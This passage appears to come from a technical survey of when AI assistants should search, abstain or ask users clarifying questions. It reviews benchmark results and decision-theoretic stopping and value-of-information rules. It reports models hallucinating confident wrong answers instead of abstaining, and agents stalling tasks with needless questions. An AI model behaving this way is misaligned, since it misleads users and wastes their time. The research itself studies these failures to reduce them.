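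Models that know more are not always more cautious. Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but it has the highest hallucination rate in the table, nine percentage points above that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

Because the models had no tools, the test doesn't show how often they would fail to search, but it does suggest how useful their own doubt would be as a trigger for searching. If an assistant based on Carbon searched whenever the model would otherwise abstain, it would look up most of what Carbon doesn't know. With Opus 5.5, the same rule would miss half of what the model doesn't know. Some of these models may recognise gaps in their knowledge when they can search and still guess when they can't, but the test can't show whether they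 do.

The longer trend is also hard to judge. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the original test, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or public, revised ambiguous ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

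The announcement also explains why a model with a search tool still needs a good memory. A software developer who asks about "MCP" clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find unrelated pages.

### Searching too much

The opposite error is to look up what the model already knows. *SMART* (2025) defines a tool overuse rate, which is how often a model given tools uses them on questions it can answer correctly without them. In one trial, the agent programs XAgent and AgentGPT called tools repeatedly across 50 tasks that ideally needed none.

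This rate overstates the waste because it counts a search as overuse whenever the model's memory turns out to have been correct. In the worked example, a model that was 70% sure was right to search, yet seven in ten such searches would count as overuse. Using a tool that cannot help at all is a clearer mistake. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) separates redundant use, where the model already has the knowledge, from irrelevant use, where it wrongly attributes an ability to a tool and calls that tool to cover a gap in its reasoning.

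Xie and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their test has 1,188 questions and pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar length and subject. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" Nine models answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. Another language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders 84% of the time.

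| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

The measure of resource use counts one unit for each token the model writes, a quarter unit for each token it reads and 500 units for each search, then divides the total by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. On average, searching raised accuracy by 13 points, lowered abstention by seven points and doubled the units used per correct response.

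One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the average drop in abstention. Its rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average. The unanswerable questions also include ambiguous ones, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", and ones with false premises. On clear questions whose answers nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, those eight models abstained about 63% of the time with or without search. So when the request is clear, over-searching mainly wasted computation for most of these models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

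The waste can be large. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, from low to high, the cost per correct response nearly tripled, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%. A version of o4-mini built for long research reports had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, but it cost more than 200 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search. Few people would wait for a research report to answer a simple question, such as how many cubs a tiger has.

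Models also search more when their sources are poor. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of other web pages, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point, but the cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold as the models kept searching. Models did almost as well with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as with the current one. Most of the test questions must therefore concern settled facts, so the experiment is little help in understanding how models handle changing facts, for which searching matters most.

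### When better sources cost more

Some web pages are free, while others require payment or a licence. Wu and colleagues tested whether systems can decide which paid pages are worth buying. They gave each passage in a large web collection a cost of 0, 1 or 4, based on how hard its website was to access, and added medical textbooks at the highest cost. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then answered 100 questions from each of five question sets, two of them medical.

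The researchers first tried fixed formulas for choosing the passages. One took the most relevant passages that fitted the budget, another ranked them by relevance per unit of cost, and a third looked for the combination with the greatest total relevance within the budget. No formula was best across all the collections, and a bigger budget did not reliably produce better answers. Of 50 combinations of model, formula and collection, only ten scored highest at the largest budget.

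The way the researchers assigned costs may be part of the reason. They used a language model to sort the 20,000 largest websites, but assigned costs to the rest at random, in the same proportions. About 27% of the web passages therefore had a cost unrelated to their source, and paying more for them was unlikely to yield better evidence. The textbooks did not have this problem, yet larger budgets still did not reliably help on the medical questions.

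Next, the models were shown the question, the evidence so far and the remaining budget at each step, and chose whether to answer or retrieve one more passage, and how much of the budget to use on it. On everyday questions that people had typed into Google, Qwen used an average of 0.5 out of a budget of 20 and scored 50 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, against 45 for the best fixed formula. Llama used 13.5 and scored 47. With only 100 questions, each score could be off by about nine points, so the gap in quality may be due to chance, but the gap in budget use is far too large for that.

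When the budget for medical exam questions rose from 20 to 30, Llama's average use rose from 18 to 27 and its score fell from 60 to 56, while Qwen's use and score hardly changed. Llama apparently treated the budget as an amount to use up. A cap limits the harm from searching too much, but the model still has to detect when it has enough evidence.

Stopping early has its own risk. Qwen scored 30 on questions that require combining facts from several pages, while the best fixed formula scored 41. The set-up made these questions harder than necessary because the model could search only with the user's original wording, whereas most current assistants can write a new query after reading the first page.

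### When to stop searching and abstain

Each further search should pass the same test as the first. Later searches are usually less likely to help, because earlier ones would already have found any page that was easy to find. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini use from 0 to 19 searches, the first search greatly improved accuracy on answerable questions. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse. The right number of searches depends on the question and the search tool, but a run of searches that turns up nothing new is a good reason to stop.

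The assistant must then decide whether its best answer is good enough to give. Suppose the assistant is right with probability *q*, a wrong answer does *V* dollars of harm, and finding the answer elsewhere would cost the user *a* dollars. The assistant should answer only when the expected harm, (1 − *q*)*V*, is less than *a*. If finding the answer elsewhere costs 30 cents, the assistant needs to be more than 70% sure when a wrong answer does $1 of harm, and more than 97% sure when it does $10 of harm. AA-Omniscience's overall score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so its threshold is 50%, which is too low for a question about a tax deadline.

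Search results seldom make it obvious that a question has no answer, because people mostly write about what they know. For the unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the material that Xie and colleagues' models retrieved indicated that there was no answer. The models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved pages indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all the pages seemed to support an answer, though the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. When the researchers planted ten pages per question stating that it had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked many of those pages too low for the models to see.

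Simple instructions worked better. Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50% to 60% and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised the rate to 63% but reduced accuracy slightly more. Both changes are worthwhile if unanswerable questions are common, as they were in this test. An assistant that seldom gets such questions would benefit less, and the loss in accuracy would apply to nearly all its requests.

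An assistant that can't answer after searching can still save the user some work. If the tax authority hasn't yet published this year's deadline, the assistant can give last year's date, say that it is last year's, and link to the page where the new one should appear.

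## When something is missing: search for it or ask the user

"Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the number of people. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a request whose missing details are in different places. Past reservations show which restaurant is the usual one, but only the user knows how many people are coming tomorrow and when. The assistant also needs to know whether a table is free, which it can check on the booking page.

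### Where the missing detail can be found

Public sources hold facts that are the same for everybody, such as opening hours and filing deadlines. Records the assistant has permission to read, such as files, a calendar, past orders and earlier conversations, hold facts about the user. Searching them spares the user a question but can expose more than the task requires. An assistant that goes through a year of email to find a shoe size will also read about the user's health and finances, and many people would rather type the size. Only the user knows the wishes they have never written down and the plans they made this morning.

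In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents (assistants that use tools to carry out a task in several steps) handle requests from customers of a shop and an airline. The missing information was in the company's systems and rules in 89.1% of cases, and with the customer in 10.9%. The split would be different for other work. Most customer-service steps depend on orders, prices and policies held in the company's database, whereas choosing a gift depends much more on what the user knows about the recipient.

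In one of their examples, an agent sensibly asked about a customer's preference but also asked for a ticket number that it could have looked up. In another, an agent looked up the reservation and the available flights but didn't ask what the customer meant by a "later" flight, and booked the wrong one.

Li and colleagues' system, PROUR, tries to detect which source it needs before each step. It generates several guesses at the user's goal and estimates, for each guess, how likely each possible next action is to be right. It then measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The total splits into two parts:

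total uncertainty = disagreement between the guesses + average uncertainty within each guess.

Suppose "later" could mean later that day or on a later date, and each reading leads to a different obvious action. The whole bit of uncertainty is then about the user's goal, so the system should ask. Now suppose the date is clear but the ticket may or may not allow changes. Changing the flight and refusing are then equally likely to be right whatever the user's goal, so the system should check the fare rules. If uncertainty is high both about the goal and about what to do given the goal, PROUR asks first, because what to look up may depend on the user's reply.

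With small models, PROUR completed 28% of τ-bench tasks, about 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. It still failed on most tasks, so this is only modest evidence for the method. But separating the two parts is useful however a system estimates them.

An assistant can stall a task by asking the user for information that is already on record. In a case from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a customer wants to book a flight for a friend, doesn't know the friend's date of birth, and tells the agent that it is in the friend's profile. The agent keeps asking for either the date of birth or the friend's user ID. The paper classifies this as a missed lookup.

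Asking a question can also make the result worse when the user has less information than the source. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites for different simulated users, describes an agent that asked which year the user meant. All four users replied 2025 or 2026, but the site's data were for 2024, and all four attempts failed. With the original request, the agent asked no question and succeeded. If it had looked at the site first, it would have known which years to offer.

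*Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a change to the planning instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tells the agent to explore the code before asking about anything it could learn there, and to ask early about preferences and trade-offs. If it has looked for a fact and still has several possible answers, it may ask the user, and should then list them and recommend one.

### Why past choices do not settle a present preference

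A record of past choices shows what the user chose, given the options, prices and occasion at the time, but usually not why. If the user booked an aisle seat on six flights in a row, they may prefer the aisle, or the window seats may have sold out. They may also have been booking for someone else or have accepted the app's default.

Some records are therefore safer to rely on than others. A date of birth doesn't change. Last year's tax return is good evidence of where the user files, unless they have moved abroad. But last month's dinner for two is poor evidence of how many people are coming to dinner tomorrow.

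Ning and colleagues built their test around this difference. Agents operate 26 simulated iPhone apps for an invented user, Jordan Avery, and receive a history of 3,051 things Jordan has done. Each of the 130 requests leaves out details. The history settles some of them, while a language model playing Jordan holds the rest and reveals them only if the agent asks. In 34 of the tasks, the obvious reading of the history is wrong or unusable:

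- In 11 tasks, the request overrides a habit, as when someone who always takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip.
- In 10, recent choices depart from the long-run pattern, as when a user with mostly window seats on record has picked the aisle for months.
- In 13, the usual option is unavailable, and the agent has to tell the user and either choose an acceptable substitute or stop.

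The best of seven agents, based on Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It was right on 76% of the choices that depended on the history, compared with 51% of those that depended on asking the user. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user had, and no other agent asked for more than 26%. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary because the agent asked for something that was irrelevant, was in the history or had already been requested. When the researchers added a separate step for clarifying questions, the agents asked for more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

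Real histories are messier than Jordan's. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, the researchers edited the history to make the preference clear, so the test probably understates how hard it is to read a history. They also tried to make the answers that only the user knew differ from the apps' default settings, so that an agent could not succeed by accepting the defaults. In practice defaults are often fine, so the test probably exaggerates the harm of not asking.

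### Searching, asking and guessing in DiscoBench

Sometimes an agent discovers that a request is ambiguous only after it has started searching. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a test for this situation. It has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, on 11 subjects from video games to medicine. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer leads to the next, and at each step the agent can search the web, ask the user or answer. A wrong answer ends the task.

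The researchers started with chains that had a single correct path and added 463 ambiguities to them, between one and three per task. In one original question, a game by the studio Pathea Games had won the bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The researchers changed this to "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. In ordinary use, an agent that picked the wrong game could go on to find a real publisher and reach a real answer with no sign of its mistake.

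| Type of ambiguity | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several things fit the description | 176 | Two games by one studio have won awards |
| A detail is false | 125 | The user calls the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi" instead of the "Land of Windmills" |
| The date or version is unclear | 109 | A footballer came on as a substitute in two matches in March and April |
| The standard is unclear | 53 | The "top three" beer festivals could be the world's or China's |

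An assistant should usually correct a false detail rather than ask about it, but these false details keep the assistant from knowing what the user is asking about. A search won't show which country the "Land of Hajimi" is, because the researchers made up the name.

A language model simulated the user. It had one clue for each planted ambiguity, such as the name of the award, and gave that clue only when the agent asked about that ambiguity. If the agent asked about something else, the simulated user replied that this was not what needed clarifying.

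The researchers tested 11 models with two sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions already told the agent to ask if searching could not identify a single answer. The second set added a warning that the questions usually fit several candidates, that the user held the distinguishing facts, and that the agent should not guess. The table gives results for five models and the average for the ten with valid results under both sets. The eleventh, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 27.5% with the ordinary instructions, but its usage filters blocked too many of the runs with the added warning. Detection F1, the measure ConvAI3 used, shows how well the agent asked at ambiguous steps and only at those steps. It is given here as a percentage.

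| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: warned | Detection F1: ordinary | Detection F1: warned | Questions per task: ordinary | Questions per task: warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 75.6% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% | 68.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 39.6% | 52.4% | 0.61 | 1.10 |
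| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 51.8% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Average of ten | 28.6% | 33.7% | 45.3% | 64.9% | 0.55 | 1.05 |

Much of the difficulty came from the ambiguities. On the original, unambiguous questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and Doubao 71.4%. Removing search also lowered scores sharply, from 43.1% to 2.4% for Doubao and from 40.8% to 19.9% for Gemini, because the user's clues narrowed the candidates but did not supply the answers.

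The warning made agents much better at noticing ambiguity but raised average accuracy by only five points. An agent must get every step right to complete a task, so noticing one more ambiguity often just means it reaches another step where it can fail. It also has to ask a good question and use the reply. With the ordinary instructions, Qwen3.6-Max almost never asked, but when it did, 95% of its questions were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 79% of its questions were on target. It asked the right question and then passed the step in only 61% of cases. A developer would therefore need to fix different problems in the two models.

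### Why more searching did not help

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models had all reached.

| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Searched more than three times, then guessed | 51.9% |

When two candidates fit a description, agents that guessed were right only slightly more than half the time. More searching could not help them choose, because the pages about *Portia* and *Sandrock* are accurate but don't show which game the user remembers. When several candidates fit everything the user has said, the assistant should stop searching and ask the user for a detail that distinguishes them.

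These differences compound over several steps. At each approach's average success rate, an agent that guesses would get through three ambiguous steps 18% of the time, compared with 81% for one that searches and then asks. Yet the models searched and then asked at only about a third of these steps on average. They almost never asked before searching, so the test can't show whether asking straight away works as well as searching first.

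The comparison probably overstates the benefit of asking, because Tao and colleagues did not randomly assign agents to ask or guess. An agent may search more on harder steps, which would make heavy searching look worse than it is. This could explain the gap of less than five points between the two kinds of guessing, which was slightly reversed for one of the nine models. It is unlikely to explain the gap of about 40 points between asking and guessing, which was large for every model.

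A more serious limitation is that the simulated user always had a useful answer. The researchers kept an ambiguity only if one clue could resolve it, and they gave the user that clue. Real people forget, misunderstand the question or never knew the name of the award. They can also be vaguer or more talkative than a language model playing a user. The accuracy score also doesn't penalize questions, so the test shows that asking can help a search that would otherwise fail, but not whether users would find the questions worth answering.

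Agents also generally noticed false details more easily than unclear standards or descriptions that fitted several things. A search for the "Land of Hajimi" finds nothing, which clearly signals a problem, whereas a search for the top three beer festivals finds a good list, so nothing seems wrong. Su and Cardie's models likewise asked less often once they had a relevant passage. An assistant that looks for a second candidate before accepting the first would catch more of these cases.

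### When a search tool crowds out questions

Forcing agents to ask is a more direct test of whether asking helps. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *InteractComp* with 210 questions, about two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. To write each one, they took an obscure subject and a popular one that resembled it, and described only what the two had in common. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. It sounds like baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which players strike a puck with a long whip-like rod and defenders stop it with wooden boards.

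The agent had up to ten rounds to search, ask or answer. The simulated user knew the distinguishing details but could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, answering 13.73% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details at the start, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 71.50%.

| What GPT-5 could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.6% |
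| Search | 9.5% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% |
| Questions without search | 25.2% |
| All the missing details, without search or questions | 67.9% |

GPT-5 did better without the search tool than with it. Searching could not identify the sport, but it gave the model an alternative to asking, and the model used less than a third of its ten rounds for questions. On a sample of 50 tasks, raising the limit from 5 to 20 rounds increased the average number of questions asked only from 1.1 to 1.9.

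Deng and colleagues then required agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. On the same sample, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions and 20% when it had 20 rounds and could choose whether to ask. The sample had only 50 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but because the researchers imposed the change, it is better evidence of cause and effect than DiscoBench's comparison. Most users would not put up with eight questions, and forced questions did not help every model. GPT-4o-mini never got above 6% with them, and when free to choose, it asked in 74% of rounds and scored 7%. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions and made three searches, all about features of hockey, and then answered "Ice Hockey".

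These scores don't estimate how assistants handle everyday requests. The researchers revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without the user's help, so the final questions were unusually hard. They also told agents not to ask the user to confirm a named candidate, so agents couldn't ask the natural question "Do you mean baseball?" When the simulated user could reply in ordinary sentences, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 25.7%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The best agents now ask somewhat more, but in *PersonaCUABench* only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks.

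### How many failed searches are enough

In both tests, searching could not supply the missing detail at the ambiguous point. Often the assistant doesn't know whether a search can supply it. For example, a manager who asks an agent to choose a supplier may have specified the longest acceptable delivery time in an earlier order, or may never have written it down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this example for a mathematical model of when to search and when to ask.

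Let *p* be the probability that the detail is in the records. If it is, each search finds it with probability *α*. A search can fail because the agent missed the detail or because the records don't contain it, and each failure makes it more likely that they don't.

After *k* searches, the chance that the detail is in the records and all the searches missed it is *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*. The chance that it was never there is 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is in the records despite *k* failures is the first of these divided by their sum. Multiplying by *α* gives the chance that the next search succeeds:

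q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the detail is in the records falls from 60% to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, and the next search has a 21% chance.

Suppose the agent has already sent the user a question, has no other work to do, and the user is away. It can wait or search again. Time passes in equal periods, and the model uses these costs:

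- Each search costs *c*.
- Each period of delay costs *w*.
- Answering the question costs the user *η* in time and effort.
- The user is available in any period with probability *a*, so the expected wait is 1/*a* periods.

A successful search saves the user from answering and saves the agent the rest of the wait, for a total of *η* + *w*/*a*. The agent should search again when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

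q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

*q*(*k*) falls with every failure, so the agent can stop searching for good once the inequality no longer holds. In the example from Wang and colleagues, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, each period of delay and each answer from the user carry a penalty of 1, and the user is available half the time. The expected wait is two periods, so a successful search avoids a penalty of 3, made up of 2 for the delay and 1 for the answer.

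| Failed searches so far | Chance the detail is in the records | Chance the next search succeeds | Expected saving from searching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.07 |

After four failures, another search is still slightly worthwhile, but after five the agent should stop searching and wait. Five searches would find the detail 58% of the time, and unlimited searching would raise that only to 60%. The stopping point doesn't depend strongly on how busy the user is. If the user were available in only one period out of ten, the agent should stop after seven failures instead of five.

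The agent also has to decide when to send the question. Notifying the user interrupts them even if they never have to answer, and *κ* is the penalty for that interruption. A search that succeeds before the agent asks avoids this penalty, so a higher *κ* favours more searching first. In the example, the agent should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When *κ* is 60, the agent keeps searching past the point where it would stop if the question were already waiting for the user.

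The model is simpler than real searching. It treats every search as an independent attempt, so repeating the same query doesn't count as a new attempt. It assumes that anything the agent finds is correct, although an old order may give a delivery limit that no longer applies. In the model, the agent also has to know *p*, *α* and *a* in advance, and it can't proceed on a guess and fix the result later. The exact stopping point is therefore less useful than the reasoning behind it. A few varied searches that find nothing are good evidence that the answer isn't in the records, and the likely wait for the user determines how much searching is worthwhile in the meantime.

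### Asking first and withdrawing the question

Wang and colleagues show that searching first and asking the user only if that fails can be the wrong order when the agent has other work to do. The agent choosing a supplier may still need to calculate what each offer would cost with shipping, which it can do without knowing the delivery limit. If it asks for the limit at the start, the user can answer while it does the calculation, which would have to wait if the agent searched first.

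To show the effect, they use a case in which one search is enough to establish whether the detail is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is. A search costs 0.1. Notifying the user, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and the user is available half the time. An agent that asks first continues searching if the user turns out to be away, and withdraws the question if it finds the detail. The model gives these expected total costs:

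| | Search first, ask if it fails | Ask first, search if the user is away | Ask and wait, with no searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 | 4.00 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search first. With one period of work left, it should ask first, but only if it can keep searching and withdraw the question. If asking forced it to stop searching, asking first would cost 4.00, and searching first would again be better.

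The gain here is small, at 0.05 out of 3.60. The task finishes three-quarters of a period sooner on average, but the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the designer values the user's attention. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, the option to withdraw questions reduced total cost in every case they tried, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average depending on the search success rate and the amount of other work. In 19% to 40% of cases, it also led the user to answer more questions. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not necessarily using its user's time well.

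An agent can keep searching while it waits for the user's reply only if the interface allows it. Claude Code's question tool does not, because it stops all work until the user replies. An agent that can continue must also withdraw the question promptly once it finds the answer, or the user may spend time replying to one that no longer matters.

### Several agents sharing one person

Many people now run several agents at once. A developer might have one agent asking which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The developer can answer only one question at a time, so one agent has to wait.

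Searching is more valuable when a second agent is stuck behind the first and can only wait for the user. Suppose the user is available in one period out of four, so the expected wait is four periods. Each period of delay counts as a loss of 1, an answer from the user as 0.5, and a search as 1.5. A search has a 24% chance of success. For an agent on its own, a search is expected to save 0.24 × (0.5 + 4) = 1.08, which is less than the 1.5 lost by searching. With a second agent waiting, a successful search also saves that agent about four periods of delay, so the expected saving rises to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04 and the search is worth making.

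Adding a task can change which of the existing questions the user should answer first. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the user is always available and none of the agents has other work. Task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. With only these two tasks, the user should answer A's question first while B's agent searches. Adding a third task, C, which only the user can resolve, reverses the order. If the user answers B first, A's agent has a 75% chance of finding its own answer, which leaves the user free for C. No fixed priority score for each task can give the right order in both situations. Such reversals are rare, occurring in 2% of nearly 4,000 simulated sets of three tasks.

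Wang and colleagues propose a central controller that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and accounts for that delay whenever it decides whether to ask. They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could calculate the best possible result.

| How the agents decide | Average cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
| The controller counts delays to other tasks | 0.07% |
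| The same method, ignoring other tasks | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% |

With so few tasks, most of the benefit came from weighing searches against questions sensibly. Accounting for the other agents added little, but it mattered more as the number of tasks grew. With 48 tasks, the controller reduced costs by 12% compared with the same method ignoring other tasks.

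The researchers also tested the controller with language-model agents on sets of four purchasing tasks, using a scripted user. When the user was seldom available and searching was expensive, agents that ignored each other never searched and sent all four questions to the user. With the controller, they averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions, and saved 11% on average. The saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks, although the mathematical model predicted a similar saving of 9%. When the user was always available, coordinating the agents helped little or not at all.

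## When only the user knows: ask, or answer on an assumption

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. A search would confirm both names but wouldn't show which film the user means. The assistant can ask, or it can answer for the more likely film and risk being wrong.

### A rule for two readings

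Suppose a request has two readings, and the assistant can put a number on four things:

- *p* is the probability that the user means the likelier reading.
- *G* is the gain from a right answer.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong answer.
- *c* is what a question costs the user in time and effort.

If the assistant answers on the likelier reading, the expected result is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, and the reply settles which reading is right, the result is *G* − *c*. Asking is better when

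(1 − p)(G + L) > c.

The left side is the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by how much worse a wrong guess is for the user than a right one. That difference is *G* + *L* because the user misses the gain and suffers the loss.

This treats a wrong answer as final, but often the user can see that it is wrong and say so. They then get the right answer after all, at an extra cost *r* for reading the wrong answer, typing a correction and waiting again. Answering at once is now worth *G* − (1 − *p*)*r*, so the assistant should ask only if

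(1 − p)r > c.

*G* and *L* don't affect the comparison because the user ends up with the right answer either way. With two possible readings, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so asking can be better only if a correction is more than twice as burdensome as a question.

The table applies these rules, with a right answer adding 1 point and a question subtracting 0.1. In the last row, the user has asked the assistant to delete "the old client folder", but there are two such folders and no backup.

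| Request | *p* | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Best choice | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film question, no correction possible | 0.80 | G + L = 1 + 0 | 0.20 | Ask | 90% |
| Film question, easy to correct | 0.80 | r = 0.3 | 0.06 | Answer | 67% |
| Permanent deletion | 0.95 | G + L = 1 + 5 | 0.30 | Ask | 98.3% |

The assistant is more confident about the folder than about the film, but it should always ask about the folder. If it used a single confidence cutoff for all requests, it would get at least one of these cases wrong.

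Both rules assume that the user's reply tells the assistant what it needs to know. If the reply does so only with probability *s*, and otherwise tells it nothing, the left side of each rule must be multiplied by *s*. For the film question with no chance of correction, asking is not worthwhile if fewer than half of the replies help.

The correction rule also assumes that the user notices the mistake. If they notice only with probability *d*, the assistant should ask when

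(1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)(G + L)] > c.

For the film question, answering immediately is then best only if the user would notice at least 71% of wrong answers. That condition is hard to meet, because many people who could spot the wrong actor wouldn't have needed to ask.

### Information that changes nothing

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version of the rule for any number of readings and possible answers. The assistant finds the answer with the best expected result given what it knows now. Then, for each reply the user might give to a question, it updates its probabilities and finds the best answer again. The value of information is the average result after the reply minus the result of answering now:

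value of a question = Σ (probability of reply × best expected result after that reply) − best expected result now.

The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the downside of asking. When a request has two possible readings and the user's reply would settle which one is meant, the question's value is (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*).

Asking whatever would reduce the assistant's uncertainty most can favour useless questions. Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight to London on Friday. The assistant could ask whether the trip is for a holiday, work, a wedding or a family visit. If all four are equally likely, the reply carries two bits of information, but the cheapest flight is the same in every case, so the question is worth nothing. The assistant could instead ask whether the user is checking a suitcase. If 90% of travellers on this route don't, the reply carries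 less than half a bit on average. But if baggage fees make a different airline $40 cheaper for the other 10%, asking saves travellers an average of $4.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This is a reasonable shortcut when a tool needs every detail before it can run, because almost anything the assistant learns about the goal then affects the result. It works less well when the assistant could learn many things about the user that don't matter for the task.

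Ignoring the time and effort involved, an assistant that reasons correctly can't expect to do worse by asking a question, because it can always ignore the reply and give the answer it would have given anyway. In the ConvAI3 challenge, however, bad questions could do harm because the scoring program used every reply.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this calculation into a working method called REVOIR. For ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

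1. A language model writes five guesses at what the user means and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The program scales the ratings to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user who meant each guess. The weighted average is the expected score for answering now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user who meant each guess, which makes 25 replies. After each reply, it updates its guesses, drafts a new answer and rates that answer too.
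4. The program averages the ratings for each question and subtracts the cost of reading it and writing a reply. If the best question scores higher than answering now, the assistant asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it gives the answer.

Suppose REVOIR assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning the 1947 *Miracle on 34th Street*, 30% to the 1994 remake and 10% to a 1973 television version with Sebastian Cabot. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, "Edmund Gwenn", the answer for the 1947 film, has an expected score of 0.6. Asking which version the user means raises the expected score to 1, a gain of 0.4. Asking only whether they mean the television version raises it to 0.7, because a "no" still leaves two films.

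REVOIR can also account for corrections. Here it estimates a 40% chance that the user will correct its answer, which is 1 minus the probability of its top guess. If a correction leads to the right answer, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as asking which version the user means. REVOIR asks only when asking is worth more, so it would answer "Edmund Gwenn" and wait for any correction.

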